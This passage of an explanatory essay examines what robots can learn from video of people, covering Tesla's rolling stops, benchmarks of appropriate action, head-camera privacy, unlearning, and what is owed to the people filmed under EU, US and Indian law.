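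We can test whether something is a convention like this by imagining that everyone else did the opposite and asking whether the right thing to do would change. If everyone else put the fork on the right, the robot should too. The same goes for which side of the road to drive on, although the stakes are much higher. But if every cook stopped washing their hands after touching raw turkey, the bacteria would still be there, and a robot would have as much reason as before to clean its gripper.

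Even the fork example assumes that the robot should make things easy for the guests, and that premise doesn't come from the footage. It is easy to overlook because hardly anyone would dispute it.

### Rolling through stop signs

American drivers are supposed to stop completely at stop signs, but many only slow down. Tesla has had to deal with this twice, first in software it designed to roll through some intersections, and later in software it trained on video of human drivers.

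Tesla designed a "rolling stop" function and sent it to some owners in October 2020 as part of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) an hour. It worked only if the owner had switched it on, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

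After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function through a software update. The company knew of no collisions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The regulator disagreed, writing in its recall letter that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash (NHTSA, 2022). A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely at stop signs among the reasons.

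The 2022 filing describes a deliberate design and doesn't mention training video, so it isn't evidence that a machine picked up a bad habit from people. Version 12 of the software is a better example because it learns from video recorded by customers' cars. It imitates drivers instead of maximising a reward, but it also raises the question of whether footage of what people do shows what they think is right. The evidence about version 12 comes from Tesla's own people, through the motoring press and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, not from the regulator.

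*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive that Musk broadcast live in August 2023. Musk said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed down, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that in data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5% of people actually stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted on it.

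If Elluswamy's figure is right, 10,000 clips of drivers at stop signs would include about 50 full stops. Suppose a model reproduces the mix of behaviour in its training data. For the car to stop fully 99% of the time, each of those 50 clips would have to count about 19,700 times as much as a clip of a rolling stop. The decision to stop would then come almost entirely from whoever set the weights.

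Tesla also selects which human driving its system learns from. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from the biography in which Shroff, a Tesla employee, says that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". People graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The grades showed which driving people approved of, which is the information Russell's argument calls for. The car still rolled through a stop sign. Perhaps the graders didn't mind rolling stops, since a driver can presumably make them and still keep a five-star rating.

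The 0.5% figure is strong evidence that rolling is possible and that other people mostly put up with it, but much weaker evidence that drivers think it is right. Some may believe that a full stop on an empty road is pointless. Others may roll through a junction every morning but be furious when somebody does it outside their child's school. Asking drivers would help separate the two groups. Teslarati, summarising Isaacson, reports that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate this kind of rule-bending.

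Another argument for rolling through stop signs is that it is partly a convention. If almost nobody stops completely, a car that does may surprise the driver behind. But much of the danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists, and a count of what drivers do at the stop line leaves out their choices. If a pedestrian waits on the kerb because she doesn't trust an approaching car, the road just looks clear.

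### What a progress reward leaves out

Household robots can also achieve their goals in ways that harm other people. Suppose a robot is carrying plates to the kitchen, and a child has left a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. Going straight across it takes 10 steps, and going around takes 12. With a progress reward that adds up to 1 over the trip and a discount γ of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.65 and the detour 0.60. The robot will drive over the jigsaw unless another part of its reward favors the detour by more than 0.05.

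The same reward has no term for courtesy. A robot told to clear the table makes as much progress by taking a plate from someone who is still eating as by taking an empty one. The reward also omits the interests of people who have nothing to do with the task. A robot vacuuming the hall makes as much progress at three in the morning as during the day, even if the noise disturbs the neighbours.

Safety is missing as well. Liang and colleagues write that robots may get into safety-critical states that Robometer is "not pre-trained to predict", and suggest giving it a separate output trained on safety labels. Robometer does detect some accidents. In 100 recordings of a robot arm across seven tasks, it detected failures with an average score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. But these were all failures at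 the task, and a robot that scalds somebody while delivering a cup has still completed its task.

Engineers could try to list everything else that matters, but Quanta Magazine (2020) points out that such lists are always incomplete. People's behaviour may help, because it leaves traces of preferences that nobody thought to write down, such as a jigsaw that somebody put on the floor. Russell (2019) suggests on a slide that leaving things alone is usually good, because the world is already roughly the way that people acting on their preferences have made it.

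Researchers could therefore subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot disturbs something the task doesn't require it to touch. In the example, any penalty above 0.05 would make the robot go around the jigsaw. But people also leave things lying around through neglect, so the same penalty would protect a week-old pizza box.

### Can models tell what is appropriate?

Another option is to have a second model judge whether an action is appropriate. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models do this, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos from Ego4D. In one video, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. In a separate task, it selects all the actions that would be sensible.

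An AI model drafted the options. Other models removed questions answerable without the video, and two people checked each remaining question and corrected the answers where necessary. People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. In a sample of 100 tasks, most of the models' errors came from misjudging which actions were sensible or which norm mattered more, and less than a quarter came from misperceiving the scene. Showing GPT-4o similar solved examples raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%.

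These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do much better. The human score is also high partly because the checks favoured questions on which people agreed. All the annotators lived in the United States, so a model could lose points for knowing the customs of the place where the video was filmed. Rezaei and colleagues call the benchmark descriptive rather than prescriptive, meaning that it records people's norms without endorsing them. But the norms it records are injunctive, because they are the annotators' judgements about what should happen next in the scenes the volunteers filmed.

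*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines scenes where reasonable people could disagree. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 AI-generated household images. In one, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crying against the wall, and the robot can either mop up or comfort her. The researchers tested ten fairly small models that roboticists use. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to give privacy a low priority. Neither choice in the hallway is simply correct, so these preferences can't be marked right or wrong.

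The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the one behind a model's own choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, it did so 13% to 25% of the time. The paper gives no human score, but random guessing would score about 20%, and six of the ten models did worse. This seems fixable, since one model rose from 18% to 78% on conflicting requests in the test set after training on part of the benchmark.

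In LUDIUS, by contrast, models almost always followed household rules that contradicted common custom. Those rules were concrete, while "prioritise privacy" doesn't specify what privacy requires. When Han and colleagues named more specific values, every model's accuracy on conflicting requests rose, but only to between 16% and 31%. Families may get better results from "don't come into the bathroom when the door is shut" than from a general request for privacy.

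Both benchmarks test how vision-language models choose from a list of actions, not rewards learned from video. Robometer started out as Qwen3-VL-4B, a larger relative of one of the models in RobotValues. But Robometer's further training concerned progress, success and which attempt was better, so anything the original model learned about privacy may have no effect on the reward.

### What footage can teach

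Footage of daily life is good evidence of what is customary, such as where forks go, and of what is possible, such as carrying four plates at once. It can also show what people tolerate, but only if someone who might object is present. The volunteers who recorded EPIC-KITCHENS were alone in their kitchens, so the lack of complaints in their videos is very weak evidence that other people would tolerate what they did.

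Suppose a man who wears a camera at home walks in with muddy shoes every day, whether or not his wife minds. More clips of his shoes won't help us learn whether she does. But suppose she would object on 30% of the days she is home if she minded, and on 1% if she didn't. A single recorded objection would then multiply the odds that she minds by 30, for example from 1:10 to 3:1. Ten days with her at home and no objection would instead divide the odds by about 32. A reward that tracks only objects and hands would miss both kinds of evidence.

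Correction is more direct, because it concerns what the robot itself did, including things that no person in the footage has done. If someone moves a fork that the robot has just laid, or switches the robot off, the robot can learn that it did something wrong. In Russell's proposal, the robot lets people switch it off for this reason, because it is unsure what they want. But correction comes after the mistake, so it can't undo damage such as a smashed heirloom.

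Stated reasons can prevent some mistakes and show how far a rule extends. If footage shows that a family never vacuums between one and three in the afternoon, the reason could be a sleeping baby, a neighbour on night shifts or a favourite television programme. If someone says "Not now, the baby's asleep", the robot learns the reason and can infer that it may start when the baby wakes up. Reasons and requests can still be mistaken. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth".

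The record of approval and disapproval also covers some people better than others. Russell acknowledges that books are very biased because they mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men. In a home, a guest or a paid cleaner may dislike what a robot does but not say so, so researchers would have to ask them separately, preferably without the owner present.

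## What is owed to the people who were filmed?

The people in the footage have interests that don't depend on whether a robot learns the right thing from them. A video of someone closing a drawer also shows what is in the drawer and the rest of the kitchen. A company may also make money from chores that person did for nothing. What anyone owes these people depends on how much the footage reveals and whether it is fair to use it without asking or paying them.

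### What a head camera reveals about its wearer

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI models can work out about the wearer of a head camera from first-person video, which can seem fairly anonymous because it rarely shows the wearer's face. The researchers used 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, whose participants gave formal consent, and 4,000 from Charades-Ego, which 112 people recorded in their homes. Crowd workers watched video of the same people from other cameras and labelled their apparent gender, race and age group, and the researchers checked the models' answers against these labels.

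The table shows the best results on the Ego-Exo4D clips. For gender, race and age, guessing means always giving the most common answer.

| What the model had to find | Guessing | Models used as they came | Models trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 61% | 73% | 72% |
| Race, from three categories | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| Age group | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Another first-person clip of the same wearer | 0.6% | 5% | 81% |
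| A third-person clip of the same wearer | 0.6% | 7% | 50% |
| Another clip from the same place | Not reported | 29% | 89% |
| The same moment from another camera | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

The age result means very little, because most of the wearers were in the same age group. The results for identity and place are more worrying, although they required extra training. According to the paper's abstract, models recovered both with 70–80% accuracy without that training, but this doesn't match the paper's results. The models could only pick the most similar clip from a test collection, so they couldn't name a stranger or find an address. Some matches may have depended on the room rather than the person. A model trained on Ego-Exo4D still found the same wearer 72% of the time in Charades-Ego, but clips of the same wearer there would usually show the same home.

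When Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the picture mattered most, the wearer's hands stood out. That is awkward because robot training depends on the hands more than anything else.

Third-person footage adds to the risk. People who wear a head camera may also appear in a friend's vlog or on a shop's security camera, and a model can combine the two views. This raised one model's accuracy at inferring the wearer's race from 45% to 61%, and another's at inferring gender from 64% to 79%, though many gains were smaller. It often helped even when the model matched the wearer with the wrong person. The closest match was the right person only half the time, but it shared the wearer's apparent gender, race or age group more than 80% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

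### What blurring leaves visible

Blurring faces would barely affect these results, since the wearer's face rarely appeared. Blurring protects other people more, but anyone who knows whose flat it is can probably guess who the blurred flatmate is. Voices are a problem too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that some glasses can record background conversations the wearer isn't part of. It adds that people may behave differently if they think somebody could be filming them.

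Some of the workers in Karur received smart glasses, which look much like ordinary ones and so are easier to miss than a camera strapped to a forehead. A survey in Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from a German industry association, found that 43% of people had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want anyone else to record them with a pair.

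A viewer can infer something about the owner's health from a pill organiser on the counter, and can learn from a week of recordings when the house is empty. Researchers could blur these details as well, but a robot has to learn what real kitchens look like. Liang and colleagues suspect that clutter made EPIC-KITCHENS useful for scoring robots, but a stranger can also learn the most from that clutter about the people who live there.

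### Does a trained reward still contain personal data?

It helps to separate the raw video from the encoder (the network that turns images into embeddings) and from the final score.

The raw video contains everything described above, and it still exists after training ends. Some rewards still require it then. DVD, for example, scores a robot by comparing it with a clip of a person, so anyone who uses DVD has to keep such a clip.

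An encoder can memorise details of particular clips if training fits it to them closely enough, even though it doesn't store the video files. No one seems to have published a test for this in a robot's reward model. Robometer started from a model with about 4 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 1.06 million recordings, which is nearly 3,800 numbers per recording. That leaves room for some detail about individual clips, but it isn't evidence that the model keeps any.

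*EgoPrivacy* measures what a model can infer from a new clip. Its results suggest that ordinary training on first-person video doesn't necessarily produce an encoder that can easily tell wearers apart. Of the models tested without extra training, the best had already been trained on first-person video, yet it found the same wearer only 5% of the time.

European regulators accept that a trained model can still contain personal data. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant. This legal test doesn't establish which models would pass.

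The score reveals much less. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, and singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33. But someone who can submit many videos may be able to work out from the scores who took part. Suppose a progress model is usually off by 2 points on clips it trained on and by 8 points on others. If it is off by only 2 on a clip of a particular worker, she was probably in the training set, which she may not have wanted her employer to know.

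Nagarajan and Grauman's reward is probably the safest, because it is only a table of how often people handle pairs of objects together. A reader could learn almost nothing about any one of the 32 volunteers from a score of 0.6 for a pan and a stove, though a very rare pair could still identify a single kitchen.

### Taking a video back

If one of those volunteers withdrew, the researchers could subtract her clips from the totals and recalculate the table. A neural network doesn't allow this. Imagine a network with one adjustable number, θ, which starts at 0. Each clip has a label y and moves θ halfway towards it:

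θ_new = θ + 0.5(y − θ)

Ana's clip has the label 8, so it moves θ from 0 to 4. Ben's clip has the label 4, so it leaves θ where it is. Ana then withdraws, and the researchers subtract the 4 that her clip added, which takes θ back to 0. But training on Ben's clip alone would have moved θ to 2. The effect of his clip depended on hers, so reversing her step does not fully remove her contribution. A real network has millions or billions of such numbers, and training changes them many thousands of times.

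The reliable solution is to retrain the network without the clip. The researchers would also have to retrain everything built on the old network, including any robot that had practised with its reward, because deleting the reward model wouldn't change what the robot had already learned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concede that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". They say that algorithms that make a model unlearn specific data may become reliable later. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes the admission but argues that the board's requirements don't always account for the problem.

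Retraining the model without one recording out of a million would often make little difference to the robot. Withdrawal is still useful for stopping new copies and future training. But once a company has trained its model, it has most of what it wanted from the video, so a right to withdraw is a poor substitute for being asked beforehand.

### Posting a video is not agreeing to train a robot

A company that didn't ask the people filmed for permission might argue that the video was public, that its model keeps only a general pattern, that nobody is worse off and that society gets useful robots. Each of these arguments holds for only some footage.

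The defence that a video was public applies at best to scraped collections such as HowTo100M, not to footage from a factory floor in Karur. *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit* (Chawake, 2026) reports that Apple has used a version of this defence in court against YouTube creators, arguing that the videos it used for AI training were never locked down.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why a video being public doesn't settle what is owed to the people in it. In her account, the setting in which people share information creates expectations about how it will be used and passed on. Those expectations depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about a rash, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's boss would violate the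 terms on which the patient shared it.

Someone who posts a video about pruning apple trees expects strangers to watch it, copy the technique and perhaps comment on it. If a company turns the video into training data, both the recipient and the terms of use differ from what the uploader expected. The uploader's daughter, who walks through the shot, may not have agreed even to the original posting.

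The EDPB's scraping guidelines take a similar position. Neither putting personal data online nor a website's failure to block automated tools amounts to consent to scraping. Users can reasonably expect developers to use their uploads if a platform is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not if it blocks scrapers and states that it doesn't allow AI training. YouTube is closer to the second kind of platform, since its terms forbid outsiders to crawl it.

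One difficulty with Nissenbaum's theory is that expectations about robot training have barely had time to form. If they just follow what companies do, people will eventually expect scraping, and it will become acceptable by default. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new use serves the purposes of the original setting. A robot that prunes trees arguably serves the purpose of a pruning video quite well, but it is harder to say that a robot trained on a family's video diary serves the purpose of the diary.

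### Who loses, and what they could have charged

If a model keeps only a general pattern, much of the worry about privacy goes away, but most of the worry about pay remains. A robot company has no use for Shoba Kirubakaran's face, but it does want the general pattern of how to pack an apron, which she has spent ten years learning.

The claim that nobody is worse off is plausible for most people in scraped video, considered individually. But they lose the chance to set a price, and free footage also weakens the position of people who film for money. The sums are easier to see for factory workers. Kirubakaran works about nine hours a day, six days a week, for $90 a month, or roughly 38 cents an hour. In China, an hour of video from a portable camera sells for at least 100 yuan, about $14. If video from Karur fetched even a tenth of that, an hour of it would sell for more than three times her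 hourly wage. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, told NPR that this is "exploitation of labor."

Other workers do get paid. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, reports that Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, pays vendors in Bengaluru to wear head cameras while they work. Paying workers is clearly better than telling them nothing, but individual payments don't address the effect the robots could have on everybody's jobs.

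Suppose that each of the 14,228 workers in a collection the size of Egocentric-100K is offered $20 to record, and that robots trained on the whole collection will later cost each of them $500 in wages. If the loss is proportional to the amount of footage, a worker who refuses gives up $20 to save about 4 cents, because her video is only about a 14,000th of the total. Each worker does better by accepting, whatever the others do, but if they all accept, each ends up $480 worse off. Even fully informed consent doesn't prevent this. To avoid it, the workers would have to bargain as a group, for example over a share of later profits or a guarantee of retraining.

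The jobs may be safe for some time. Kapoor points out that human labour in India is cheaper than robots, and Ravi Shankar, the chief executive of Objectways, also expects robots to cost more than workers there. He says his Indian clients want robots for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees or removing the stems from chillies. But Shankar's forecast could be wrong, and the footage will still be useful if robots become cheaper. Robots could also pay off sooner in the United States, where labour costs much more.

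Household robots could benefit society greatly, particularly people who can't easily cook or clean for themselves. That alone doesn't excuse companies from paying the people filmed, just as a hospital's benefit to society doesn't excuse its builders from paying the bricklayers. The benefit would justify using people's videos without asking only if asking made the robots impossible to build or much worse. Figure's payments to more than 44,000 people a week suggest that a large company can get plenty of footage by paying for it. A university laboratory can't spend $15 million on video, so it has a better case for using what is already online, especially if it doesn't sell the result.

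### Learning by watching

People learn by watching each other, usually without asking. A cook who copies a stranger's knife grip owes the stranger nothing, so it isn't obvious why a robot company should owe anything to the people in the videos its robots learn from.

One difference is scale. The cook improves only their own skills, while a company can copy what its model has learned into every robot it sells. Another is that the cook doesn't keep a recording of the stranger's kitchen. The comparison still suggests that learning from what people do is not wrong in itself, but I would be relying on it too heavily if I treated everyone on camera alike. A presenter who posted a lesson for anyone to follow has a fairly weak complaint. The flatmate in the background has a stronger one about privacy, and a worker whose employer made her record without explanation has an even stronger one.

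Footage only of people who consent may also cover fewer kinds of people, and robots would then work less well for those left out. But scraped video has large gaps too, and a company that wants footage of people in their eighties can recruit and pay some.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to video in which people are identifiable, but not to what a private person does in a "purely personal or household activity". That exception is narrow. In a case under an older law with the same exception, the EU's highest court ruled that a Czech man was not engaged in a household activity when he used a camera that also covered the public footpath, though he had put it up after his windows were broken several times (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording*, 2014).

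Hamburg's data protection officer now applies similar reasoning to smart glasses, and says wearers lose the exception if they film uninvolved people or let Meta train its AI on the recordings (Krempl, 2026, *Smart Glasses and the GDPR*). Someone who films housework for a robot company, with a flatmate in view, may therefore also be responsible under the GDPR. The company can't use the exception, which covers only private individuals.

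A company that scrapes video will probably need a legal basis other than consent, because it usually can't reach everyone in the footage. Most developers rely on *legitimate interest*. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. A robot company might struggle to prove that it needs the data, since it has to show that no less intrusive method would be equally effective, and paid footage is an obvious candidate. The EDPB's scraping guidelines, published in July 2026 as a draft for consultation, cover only generative AI, so they apply to reward models by analogy at most.

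The rules may soon change in the companies' favour. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A new article would state that developers may use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many already do this, though its legality is disputed. The member states rejected a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Replacing a worker's name with a code therefore probably won't take the footage outside the law.

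None of this is in force. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) writes that people would keep a right to object, while in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reports that the proposals remove the unconditional right to object. Both can be true, because the GDPR's ordinary right to object requires people to give grounds that relate to their own situation. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems warned in September that everything people have put into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (quoted in *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, The Irish Times, 2026).

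### Lawsuits in the United States

American creators have sued several companies for copying YouTube videos, and judges have let some of the cases go ahead. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Snap must face such claims (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). In October another judge refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, finding it plausible that the company had got around some of YouTube's technical protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A week later Apple failed to get its case dismissed (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). These rulings mean only that the claims are strong enough to proceed.

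Amazon's response to a similar suit shows how secrecy about training data can protect a company. Amazon calls the creators' allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators haven't linked its video generator to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

These four suits concern models that generate video, so none will directly decide whether a company may train a robot's reward on scraped clips. The plaintiffs are people who post videos, and their claims rest largely on copyright law. A man who appears in his neighbour's barbecue video usually owns no copyright in it, so even if the creators win and the neighbour receives money, he might get nothing.

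### Factory filming and Indian law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows more use of public data than European law does, because it doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A woman who posts a video of herself cooking therefore can't use the Act to object to scraping.

For factory footage, by contrast, the act generally requires free, specific and informed consent, after a notice that explains what the data is for. If Kirubakaran's account is right, the filming at Texworth wouldn't meet that standard. Her employer might cite an exception for data used for employment purposes, but training another company's robots is hard to describe as managing staff. However, under rules the Indian government issued in November 2025, the duties on notice and consent don't take effect until May 2027.
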